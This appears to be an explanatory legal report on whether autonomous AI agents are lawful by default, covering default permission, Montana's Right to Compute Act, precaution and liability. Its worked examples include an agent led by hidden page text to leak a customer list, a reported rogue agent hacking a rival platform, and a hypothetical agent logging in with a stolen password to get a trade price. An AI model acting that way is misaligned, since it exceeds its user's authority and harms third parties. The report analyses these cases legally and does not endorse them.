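# Are autonomous AI agents legal until banned? Default permission, licensing and liability

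## AI agents and the claim that they are legal until banned

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction. Agents browse websites, fill in forms, write code and pay for goods for their users. Most countries have no general law on whether software may do this, and companies have sold agents to the public without waiting for one. The phrase "legal until banned" is a short description of this situation. It borrows the rule, here called default permission, that private conduct is lawful unless a law forbids it. Lawyers in many countries take this rule for granted. How accurate the phrase is for agents depends on the country, the task and which of three different claims the speaker means.

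### What an agent is

A chatbot can tell the office manager of a small firm which printer toner to buy, and perhaps link to a shop, but the manager still has to buy it. A script, the older kind of automation, can make the purchase, but only if a programmer has written out each step in advance (open this page, press this button, enter this number), and it fails when the shop redesigns its page. An AI agent needs only a goal. If the manager tells it to restock toner for under $500, it works out which cartridge fits the printer, browses a shop, logs in with the firm's password, accepts the shop's terms and pays. Even this routine purchase involves contract law, payment law and the law on access to other people's computers.

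*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts agents with chatbots by calling language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) better explains how agents differ from scripts, by separating goal autonomy from solution autonomy. The user alone sets the goal, while the agent chooses the means and can change them as new information comes in. An agent can therefore surprise its user without obviously malfunctioning. For example, the manager's instruction does not rule out refilled cartridges, or a yearly subscription whose first delivery costs $480.

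For a stricter test one can turn to Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents. A system had to meet four conditions to count:

- It performs the majority of a task independently, though it may still need the user for critical decisions.
- It pursues a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant at least three tool calls on its own (a tool call is a request from the model to some other program, such as a browser).
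- It changes things in the world, and does more than converse.
- It copes with vague instructions and with new tasks.

The toner agent passes all four. A plain chatbot fails the third condition, and a script fails the second and fourth.

Public bodies have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, and reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over longer periods. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and finds that legal definitions persistently fail to separate what a model can do from how the system around it works. A legislature that wanted to ban or license agents would first have to define them, and a loose definition could cover ordinary scripts.

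In the law of agency, which uses the word in an older sense, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software does not become an agent in this sense just by being called one. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that the computer scientist's idea of an agent matches only part of the lawyer's. Both fields deal with incomplete instructions, but computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders with whom an agent deals.

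### What agents do in late 2026

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser. On 13 November 2026 the company launched a digital wallet that lets agents pay by card, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan. The user must complete a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that the company expects users later to delegate purchases within set limits, such as an amount, a category of goods or a period of time. The toner instruction, with its $500 ceiling, delegates a purchase in this way.

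The sums spent through AI agents are still tiny. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, which cites the *New York Times*. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, two thousand times as much. The agents are also not especially good at shopping. In autumn 2026 Visa tested 22 of them on 15 shopping tasks each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that only 57% of the tasks ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or did not ask the right questions.

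These figures cover only shopping, and agents also do other work, particularly inside businesses. Still, they suggest that if courts have rarely ruled on purchases by agents, it may be because there have been few purchases to dispute. Any lack of rulings is therefore weak evidence that agents are legal.

### Who can end up in a dispute

Up to five parties are involved when an AI agent acts. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the business that puts the agent into service, such as a software company that offers a purchasing agent to small firms under its own brand. The user is the person or firm for whom the agent acts, here the firm that needs toner. The website owner is the shop. There may also be an injured stranger, someone who is harmed but had no part in using the agent. Suppose a fraudulent page contains hidden text that the agent treats as an instruction, and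 the agent copies the firm's customer list into a form on that page. The customers on the list are injured strangers. Staufer and colleagues record that in 2025 security researchers found vulnerabilities of this type in Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity.

One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it builds an agent and offers it to the public. The European Union's AI Act uses the label "provider" for roughly the developer, and "deployer" for what Reed and colleagues, like most people, would call the user.

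The agent itself is not on the list because it cannot be a defendant. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most jurisdictions only a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation such as a company, can bear liability. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) stresses that agents can do things that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human did them. So when an agent does damage, courts have to look for a person or company behind it.

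Much of the current debate assumes that it is simple to find who is liable. A developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it, a user directs it, and liability falls on one or more of them. Srinivasan (2026) describes this view but doubts that it is enough. Reed and colleagues give a reason for this doubt. The developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The deployer adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, but is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. The user knows the task best but may know nothing about the weaknesses. The toner firm, for example, could not have guessed that its agent obeys hidden text. The developer might have guessed this but has never heard of the firm.

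### Some legal vocabulary

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. One example is California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, which stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Common law is the set of rules that judges in England, the United States and some other countries have built up case by case. Judges can apply those rules to a new technology before any legislature has mentioned it, so the absence of a statute does not necessarily mean that no law applies.

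A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for compensation. Negligence, the most common tort, means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The toner firm might be negligent if it gave its agent a password to the whole customer database when a purchasing account would have been enough. Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. In many countries, manufacturers are strictly liable when a defective product injures somebody.

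Agents don't fit these categories well. Negligence depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, and an agent can produce results that nobody anticipated. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* overstates the problem when it says that tort law traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harm, since careless people are liable for harm they never intended.

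Ex ante control means rules that apply before any harm, such as testing, registration, approval and licensing. An authority would be exercising it if it examined the toner agent before release. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Reed and colleagues cite, includes what is in effect a driving test for self-driving vehicles. Ex post liability means having to pay or be punished after harm has happened. A customer who sued over the leaked list would be relying on it.

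### Three claims in one phrase

The narrowest reading of "legal until banned", the no-ban reading, is that no law forbids AI agents as such. This is close to correct for the United States, where the law firm Baker McKenzie, in a note to clients, finds few laws or court decisions that explicitly refer to AI agents. But what an agent does can still be unlawful, and the same note reviews the contract, tort, agency and computer-access law that already applies. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) similarly argues that if agents negotiate copyright licences, the novelty of these dealings does not exempt them from established law.

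A bolder reading is that an agent may lawfully do whatever a person may lawfully do. This same-as-a-person reading is also a claim about what the law is, and companies have a commercial interest in it. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity defends agents that disregard the file by arguing that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant". On this view, the agent is only acting for the user, so it may open a page that the user may open.

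The argument assumes that the law treats an order the same whether a person or an agent places it. It has some appeal, since the firm wants the same toner and pays the same price either way. But *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) does not treat the matter as settled, even though it is sympathetic to users. It proposes that users *ought* ordinarily to be entitled to reach services through agents they have authorised, and criticises the way rules made for older bots constrain agents today. The proposal would be unnecessary if users already had that entitlement.

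The remaining reading treats the claim as a policy that the state should not act until somebody has shown harm. No survey of existing law could prove this right or wrong, because it concerns what governments should do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rejects it outright. Reed and colleagues object on practical grounds that supervision after the event no longer manages risk once agents act autonomously. Waiting also relies on liability law to deal with harm when it occurs. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely fits traditional liability law, but Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps that remain, above all for model developers.

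The toner purchase shows how these readings can differ. Suppose first that the shop's terms exclude automated buyers. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers ban agents from their platforms. No law forbids agents, so the no-ban reading is true. The office manager may log in and buy the cartridges, but an agent that does so breaks the shop's terms, and its login may count as unauthorised access to a computer. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, a US district court declined to accept that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission, though the order is on hold pending appeal. If the court's view prevails, the same-as-a-person reading is false for this purchase.

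The claim can also fail when an agent accepts contract terms. A manager who clicks "I accept" has had the chance to read the terms, but when an agent clicks, the firm may not have received notice of them or consented to them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers such questions about consumers' agents in *Agentic AI Part II* and finds no settled answers.

Suppose instead that a country bans shopping agents altogether. The no-ban reading is then false, and so is the same-as-a-person reading, because the manager may buy toner and the agent may not. Agents do not have the same freedom as people where the law bans them as such, but the absence of a ban does not give them that freedom.

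The policy question is separate from both. A shop might welcome agents in a country whose law treats an agent's purchase exactly like a person's, so that both descriptions of the law are true there. The agent could then meet the fraudulent page and give away the customer list, or do something worse. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* of a rogue agent that had hacked a rival platform by itself. A citizen of that country can agree the toner purchase was lawful at every step and still think the government should have required a security test before the agent went on sale. Someone in the country with the ban can likewise admit the purchase is illegal but think the legislature should have waited for evidence of harm.

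## What follows when no statute mentions agents

In England, the United States and many other countries, the office manager who wants to try a toner agent needs no statute that allows it, because of default permission. The English judge Sir John Laws stated this rule as a maxim, that everything not forbidden is allowed, and paired it with the reverse rule for public bodies, which may do only what the law allows. An official who dislikes shopping agents therefore cannot order the firm to stop using one unless a law gives the official that power.

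### A power for the state, a liberty for everyone else

Lawyers usually trace the rule for public bodies to the English case *Entick v Carrington* (1765). The Earl of Halifax, a Secretary of State, suspected John Entick of writing for *The Monitor*, a weekly paper hostile to the government, and signed a warrant to seize him and his papers. Royal messengers spent four hours in Entick's house, searched his desk, read his private papers and took some away. Entick sued them for trespass and won £300 in damages. The messengers had argued that Secretaries of State had issued such warrants since the Revolution of 1688 and that nobody had challenged them. The court held that anyone who sets foot on a neighbour's ground "must justify it by law", and that long practice by government offices did not make the warrants lawful.

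The judge may never have spoken the judgment's best-known sentence, "If it is law, it will be found in our books." Lincoln's Inn, a society of barristers that owns a manuscript report of the case, notes that the wording comes from a version printed in 1781 and does not appear in two manuscripts closer in date to the judgment. How little the court had to decide matters more for the rule. The messengers lost because what they did would have been a trespass for anybody. The case left open whether officials also need a legal power for conduct that breaks no law. Endicott, in *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?*, takes the case to rest on the view that law limits public authorities but does not specify all their powers.

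That open question came up two centuries later, when James Malone, an antique dealer, was on trial for handling stolen goods and it emerged that the police had the details of one of his telephone calls. The Home Secretary signed warrants for telephone tapping because of an administrative decision made in 1937, but no statute expressly gave anyone the power to tap. Malone sued the police and lost, though he should have won if public bodies may do only what the law allows. The European Court of Human Rights' *Malone v. The United Kingdom* (1984) sets out the 1979 reasoning of the English judge, Sir Robert Megarry. The Post Office had made the recording on its own premises, so nobody had trespassed. Malone did not own the words he spoke over the telephone, English law contained no general right of privacy, and the Post Office owed its subscribers no duty of confidence. Tapping was therefore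 lawful "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". Megarry thought that a 1969 statute, which recognised the warrants, also supported this conclusion.

In effect, the state had won by relying on the private citizen's rule. Megarry, uneasy about this, confined the decision to taps that the Post Office carried out under warrant for police work, and said that the subject "cries out for legislation". The government announced in April 1980 that it would not legislate. Malone took his case to the court in Strasbourg, which held in *Malone v The United Kingdom* that English law lacked the minimum protection to which citizens are entitled, because it did not make reasonably clear how much discretion officials had. Parliament passed an interception statute in 1985.

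A private firm with a toner agent has a stronger claim to default permission than the police did, since the principle was made for private people. But the maxim should not be applied quickly. Megarry concluded that nothing made tapping unlawful only after he had gone through trespass, property, privacy and confidence and found that each failed on the facts. Anyone who says that agents are legal until banned needs to check contract, tort, property and computer-access law in the same way, and the answer may change with the task.

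### What silence permits

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission. An act has weak permission if no rule forbids it, and strong permission if the rule-maker has considered it and decided to allow it. Every act with strong permission also has weak permission, but not the reverse. This report also uses "strong permission" for laws that protect conduct against later restriction. In most places the toner agent has only weak permission, because the legislature has not considered shopping agents and decided to allow them.

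Weak permission means that the firm commits no wrong by using the agent. It does not oblige anybody else to accept the agent, so a shop can turn it away, and a legislature can ban it without repealing anything. A strong permission can also forbid others to hinder the permitted act, as von Wright noted, but default permission alone never does.

Legal philosophers disagree about whether the law's silence permits anything. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued in *Normative Systems* (1971) that the maxim "what is not forbidden is allowed" is either trivial or unreliable. If "allowed" means weak permission, the maxim means only that what is not forbidden is not forbidden. If it means strong permission, the maxim implies that a permitting rule exists wherever a prohibiting one is missing, which is false unless the legal system contains a general rule to that effect. They held that without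 such a rule, the law has a gap. Joseph Raz disagreed in *The Authority of Law* (1979), arguing that when no legal rule counts against an act, the act is lawful and there is no gap. On his view, gaps arise where rules are vague or conflict.

In criminal law, the principle of "no crime without a law" means that a court may not convict someone of an act that was not an offence at the time. The European Convention on Human Rights contains this rule, and the US Constitution forbids legislatures to pass retroactive criminal laws. If the firm's state made it a crime to use shopping agents in 2027, prosecutors could not charge the firm for toner its agent bought in 2026. Civil law offers no such guarantee, because a judge deciding a new kind of claim can recognise a duty for the first time and make the defendant in that case pay for breaching it.

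Raz's account describes the problem with AI agents better. Existing law already covers entering other people's computers, accepting contract terms and looking after customers' data, but it is unclear how those rules apply when software does the clicking. A court deciding whether an agent's login was "unauthorised" is interpreting an existing rule, so the lack of a statute about agents does not help either side much. The lack of a statute matters more when the question is whether a firm may run an agent at all. A plaintiff or prosecutor who can name no rule against it should lose.

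### The argument, tested

Put in premises, the case for "legal until banned" is short:

- Private conduct is lawful unless some law forbids it.
- No law forbids AI agents as such.
- Therefore AI agents are lawful.

The premise is about the conduct of people and companies, who hold the liberty that default permission gives, but the conclusion is about software, which has no liberty. The argument can therefore show only that a person may use, build or sell an agent. These are separate liberties, so a state could require companies that sell agents to register without requiring the same of firms that use them. The argument does not cover attribution, the question of when an agent's action counts as its user's own.

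Default permission also has exceptions. Legislatures have reversed it for whole activities. Nobody may practise medicine without a licence, and in many places a driverless car needs approval before it goes on the road. European data protection law requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, so a toner agent that can read the firm's customer list may already need one, regardless of any law on agents.

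In most countries, no law forbids agents as such (China, which has its own section below, needs more care). But using an agent can still break the law, because the law mostly forbids acts and seldom distinguishes between the tools used to commit them. Burglary with a crowbar is illegal even though no general law forbids crowbars. Even strong advocates of freedom to use computers accept this. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts bills for state legislators to copy, has a model law on discrimination that, in ALEC's description, reaffirms that illegal content is illegal whatever technology someone used to break the law. So if the toner agent gives a false company number to get a trade discount, the firm cannot defend itself by pointing out that no fraud statute mentions agents.

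Even when lawmakers are responding to a particular tool, they may ban an act that people can also do without it. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 was a response to software that bought up concert tickets, but it forbids getting around the controls that ticket sites use to enforce purchase limits, even by hand. An AI agent can break this law even though its drafters had never seen one. The focus on acts can also help the defendant. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and if the agent made up the company number without anyone's knowledge, a prosecutor may struggle to find anyone who had that intention.

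The common law is a further problem for the argument. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes tort law as a regime that "automatically governs new technological developments" before legislatures get to them. American courts are already hearing tort suits over the kind of general-purpose model that agents run on. If the toner agent gives the customer list to a fraudulent page, the customers can sue for negligence without waiting for a statute on agents. The court may rule in 2028 on a decision the firm made in 2026, when no rule on the subject mentioned agents. So even if a lawyer can tell the firm that nobody has banned its agent, nobody can promise that using it will be free of liability.

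Outside the fields that legislatures have closed, a private person may use an agent as long as nothing done through it breaks a law that binds that person. A firm therefore does not need to ask anyone before it tries an agent, but this does not settle whether a particular purchase of toner from a website was lawful.

### The right to compute

A legislature can turn weak permission into strong permission by passing a law that expressly allows the conduct or makes it harder to restrict later. The Montana Legislature did the latter with its *Right to Compute Act* (2025). The Act protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources", which it defines so broadly (hardware, software, algorithms, networks, machine learning) that the term must include AI agents, although the Act never mentions them.

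Its central clause, *Right to compute* (2025) in the Montana Code Annotated, requires government restrictions on the lawful use of these resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The language comes from the test that American courts apply to laws that burden free speech and other fundamental rights. The government must show that its aim is of the highest importance in protecting the public, that the restriction is necessary for that aim, and that no less restrictive means would do. The courts apply a much weaker test to ordinary economic regulation, which they normally uphold unless the challenger shows that it has no rational basis.

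The Act lists four examples of compelling interests, and the list is open-ended:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by an AI system has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- stopping nuisances that data centres cause, such as noise.

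It also imposes one duty. When certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, the deployer must write a risk management policy, but only after putting the system into service.

Suppose the toner firm is in Montana and its city passes an ordinance requiring a permit to use a shopping agent. The Act covers cities and lists permits among the government actions it limits, so the firm could challenge the ordinance and the city would have to defend it. The city could point to the fraudulent page with its hidden text, since fraud is on the list of compelling interests. The firm would reply that a warning, or a rule about which passwords an agent may hold, would protect customers with less interference. The city might well lose, though it would probably win without the Act.

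The Act would not remove most of the other obstacles that the agent meets. It does not stop a private shop from excluding automated buyers, because the shop's terms are not government actions. It does not displace federal law, so federal rules on access to computers still apply, and Congress could still ban shopping agents. It does not change intellectual property law. It probably does not stop the customers from suing over their leaked data either, because it limits measures that a government body has "enacted", and judges developed negligence case by case. It also protects only use "for lawful purposes", so it does not help if the use itself is unlawful.

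This last phrase points to the Act's main weakness, because what counts as lawful depends on other laws, many of them made by the same legislature. Montana's right to compute is an ordinary statute, so it does not bind the next legislature. Legislators who wanted to ban shopping agents could pass the ban with a finding that it was necessary and narrowly tailored, or write an exception into the Act. The Act does state that the right is already part of the property and free expression clauses of the Montana constitution, but this would bind the legislature only if the courts, which interpret the constitution, agreed. For now, the strong permission is dependable against cities, counties and state agencies, but doubtful against the state legislature.

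According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis, a similar Ohio bill was more direct in that, as introduced, it restrained only political subdivisions and state agencies and did not purport to restrain the legislature.

#### Copies in other states

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* is a model bill nearly identical to Montana's law, except that it omits the duty to write a risk management policy. Several states have considered versions of it, but Montana was still the only state with such a law when ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) appeared in April.

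New Hampshire came closest to being the second state to pass such a law. A House committee backed its bill 15 to 0 and the full House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate sent it to interim study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's record of the bill. *HB 1124 (2026)*, a page by the legislation-tracking group Citizens Count, lists it as not having become law. Another New Hampshire proposal, CACR 6, also failed. It would have amended the state constitution, and so could have bound future legislatures, which Montana's Act does not. In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the Ohio House's page for *House Bill 392* did not show a later vote by the full House. Idaho's version died in committee, and South Dakota considered one, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws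 Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. South Carolina and Virginia also had bills. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), a survey by LSSC, a group that defends local government, did not list either bill as moving or failed in late April.

#### For and against

Supporters mainly argue that the burden of justification should fall on government. ALEC Action counts more than 2,000 state bills on AI and related technologies, and over 100 state laws enacted in 2025. It fears that people will have to persuade officials that a technology is lawful before they use it, and says that the right to compute "flips that burden onto the government". This is somewhat overstated, because under default permission people do not generally have to persuade officials first. The Act applies after a government has acted, and makes it justify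 a restriction that a court would otherwise have let stand. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* adds the economic argument that a clear presumption in favour of lawful computing reduces the uncertainty that drives investors away. That is plausible for a company choosing where to build a data centre, but less so for the maker of a shopping agent, who sells in every state and has to comply with the strictest state's rules anyway.

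Critics quoted by Gizmodo expect large corporations to gain the most, because the laws make it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. LSSC objects that most of these bills would hold almost any local measure on AI, even a fee or a test, to a very high legal standard. The text of Montana's law supports this objection. Its definition of computational resources covers nearly everything with a chip in it, and a small town may not have the money to prove in court that its rule is the least restrictive one available, so it may decide not to regulate at all, even where a court would have upheld the rule. The exceptions for fraud, deepfakes and data centre nuisances address part of the criticism, but they cover harms that legislators already knew about in 2025. They don't obviously cover an agent that hacks another company's platform on its own initiative, although the list is open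 and a court could add this case.

### Who has to prove what

These laws reflect a view that Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, named in the book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). In this view, people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models. Government should step in only if someone makes a compelling case that an innovation will do serious harm, and it can deal with most problems as they appear. Thierer backed Ohio's bill before the House committee in *Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (2026). Gizmodo quotes Thierer as hoping that Montana's law would encourage other states "to counter the fear-based narratives".

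Default permission does not entail permissionless innovation, since a legislature that accepts default permission can still ban a technology the day after it appears. Thierer argues that it should not do so on a guess. One reason is that people can count the victims of a product that was wrongly allowed but cannot see the benefits lost when one is wrongly banned. Another is that experience with a product produces evidence about it. Visa, for example, could test shopping agents only because companies had already put them on the market.

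The opposing view is the precautionary principle, which began in environmental policy and has weaker and stronger forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, states a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This permits early action without requiring it. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity. Applied to agents, it would require the developer to show that the toner agent resists hidden instructions before anyone may sell it.

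Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation carries risks too. If a ban on agents kept a useful security agent off the market, the ban would itself violate the principle. This is a good objection to precaution as a universal rule, but it has less force against the narrower claim that developers should carry the burden for particular irreversible harms. Copying a customer list, for example, can't be reversed the way a wrong toner order can, and the people on the list had no say in whether the agent was used.

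Developers' control of the evidence also favours precaution. A city council has neither the developer's test results nor the staff to reproduce them, so requiring the council to prove danger puts the burden of proof on the party that knows least. Thierer can reply that a duty to publish test results would be a less burdensome solution than a duty to obtain approval. That is a fair reply, but somebody would first have to impose the duty, and a Montana city that tried would have to comply with the Right to Compute Act.

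Thierer would let a government act on a compelling case, and few advocates of precaution want a licence for every script. The two sides differ about what should happen when the evidence is thin, as it is for most agents today. Suppose researchers have shown in the lab that hidden text can make a popular shopping agent give away data, but nobody has yet found a victim. A Montana city that banned the agent would have to show that the ban was demonstrably necessary, and on this evidence it would probably fail. The Wingspread rule would instead require the developer to show that the agent was safe, which the developer probably could not do either.

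## Whose act it is when an agent acts

Default permission is a liberty of people and companies, so it covers an AI agent's action only if the law attributes that action to one of them. Attribution causes little trouble when the agent does what its user wanted. If an office manager asks an agent to buy toner and it places the order, hardly anyone would deny that the firm bought the toner. Attribution becomes difficult when an agent does something unlawful that nobody asked for or foresaw.

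Suppose the only cartridge that fits the printer costs $560, over the manager's $500 limit, but a shop sells it to trade customers for $470. The agent looks for a way to get the trade price and finds a list of leaked passwords. It uses one to log in to the shop as a dental practice with a trade account and orders the cartridge, and the shop bills the dentist. A person who did this on purpose would have committed fraud and gained unauthorised access to a computer. But the manager knew nothing about it, and the developer had never seen the agent do anything similar. This seems to be what *Acting with AI* (2026) calls "autonomous drift", as opposed to cases where someone uses the agent purely as a tool or plans the conduct together with it.

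### Tool or agent in law

One answer is that the agent is a tool. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, takes this view in a 2026 article. Mik (2026) reviews the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and reports that DeMott sees such software as an "instrumentality" that one party builds and another uses, and as the legal agent of neither. Software cannot be a legal agent, because agency in law exists only between persons. A legal agent can also be liable for the losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Legal capacity comes from a legislature's decision, so software doesn't acquire it by becoming more capable.

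The tool view rules out the agent as the responsible party, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. A tool's owner is not liable for all the harm it causes. If a van's brakes fail because of a fault its owner could not have discovered, the owner has not been negligent, though the manufacturer may be liable for the defect. Likewise, the dentist would have to show that the toner firm used its agent carelessly or that the developer sold a defective product.

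DeMott would still borrow some ideas from agency law, including apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a person who leads outsiders to believe that an agent may act for them is bound by what the agent does within that apparent authority, even if they privately forbade it. DeMott suggests that this could make people liable when they present a "non-person tool" to outsiders. Mik doubts that the doctrine is needed, since the user of a tool can be liable without it, and customers may not see a shop and its bot as separate entities. Apparent authority would not help the dentist in any case, because the shop believed it was dealing with the dentist, and the toner firm had done nothing to create that belief.

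A second group of scholars uses agency law as a guide. Kolt draws on it to identify problems that arise whenever one party acts for another: the agent knows more than the principal, has discretion and may not be loyal. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are off limits or when the agent must ask for consent.

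Under agency law, a human agent has authority to do what a reasonable person in the agent's position would think the principal wanted. If a purchasing clerk had placed the toner order, the clerk would have acted without authority, because no reasonable clerk would read "under $500" as permission to use a stolen password. The dentist could sue the clerk, and perhaps the employer too, since employers are often liable for what their staff do at work. If an AI agent exceeds its authority, there is no clerk to sue, so a rule that normally moves responsibility from the principal to the agent would leave nobody responsible.

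Kolt accepts that agency law has limits, because incentives, monitoring and penalties may not work on software that acts at great speed and for reasons nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, conclude that it is better to treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and to look for solutions in software design. They rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use a defined set of another program's operations. A shop that took automated orders only through an API could give the toner firm a key that did not give access to the dentist's account. But agents such as Operator type and click on ordinary web pages, where software can log in with a stolen password just as a thief can.

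Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in the loyalty that the law requires of human agents, which they find missing from current computer science. This training would help if an agent secretly favoured a shop that paid its developer, but it would not have protected the dentist, because the agent was trying to get its user a good price.

Both approaches focus on the user as principal, although the developer has more influence over the agent's general behavior. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that developers exert a persistent but hidden influence even when an agent supposedly acts for its user, and that agency law lacks the means to deal with it. The manager chose the $500 limit, but the developer's training shaped what the agent would do when it could not meet that limit, so the developer is at least as natural a defendant as the firm.

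### Standards and duties for software

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the premise that today's AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by handing work to software. They propose two remedies that the law already applies to humans and companies. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can disregard intentions and require reasonable care from the people who designed and used the program. They argue that, in general, using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

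Ayres and Balkin defend this by asking why the law ever considers a defendant's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot convict someone of making threats without proving that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of prosecution. Software has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test.

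Under their rule about substitution, the firm should pay for what the agent did if it would have had to pay for a clerk who used the password. Alternatively, the dentist could sue for negligence, which would depend partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Nobody foresaw this particular login, but courts usually ask only whether someone could have foreseen harm of the same general kind. A developer can hardly call unauthorised logins unforeseeable after the report of a rogue agent that hacked a rival platform. A small firm that bought a well-known product to order toner has a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen them.

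O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues go further in *Law-Following AI* and propose imposing legal duties on the agent itself. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law treats its actions as its own and imposes duties on it, whether or not it has rights. Rights and duties don't always go together, since children have rights but fewer duties than adults. The only historical example they give of the reverse, duties without rights, is slavery, which they reject as a model. They answer the objection that AI systems are just tools with a thought experiment about a knife that could perceive it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. They say it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so, and that an AI agent that can reason about the law is more like this knife than an ordinary one.

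On this view, the toner agent broke the law when it used the password. But it has no money to pay the dentist, and a fine would not deter it, so the law has to work through people, by requiring developers and users to make sure their agents refuse to act illegally. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves their principal. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an earlier version of the article, points out that a good henchman still avoids pointless risks, like a drug smuggler who obeys the traffic laws. The toner agent was a careless henchman, because the dentist was bound to notice the bill.

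The proposal would set a standard for the agent's conduct that does not depend on what any human knew. If a statute required developers to build agents that never use other people's passwords, the dentist could cite the login as evidence that the developer had failed to do so. Critics fear that talk of an agent's own duties will let companies blame the software. O'Keefe and colleagues intend the agent's duties to add to those of developers and users, but a legislature would have to write this into the law. They argue mainly for applying the requirement to high-stakes uses, above all government, and are unsure when it would be justified elsewhere, so it may well not cover an agent that buys toner.

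### The intent gap

If the dentist wants compensation, these theories mostly lead to the same two defendants, the firm and the developer. A prosecutor has a harder task, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template for their criminal laws, recognises four kinds of guilty mind. Roughly, people act purposely if they aim at a result, knowingly if they are practically certain of it, recklessly if they consciously disregard a serious risk of it, and negligently if they should have noticed that risk.

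The login was a forbidden act, but neither the manager nor the developer knew about it, and scholars disagree about whether software can know or intend anything. This is the intent gap, where the crime requires a state of mind that perhaps nobody involved had.

O'Keefe and colleagues would look for that state of mind in the agent. Juries already infer people's intentions from their words and circumstances. For an agent, the evidence could include its instructions, the information it received and its "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. If the toner agent had written that the shop would mistake it for the dentist, most jurors would agree that it meant to deceive. However, a chain of thought may not show how the model reached its decision. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's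 conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

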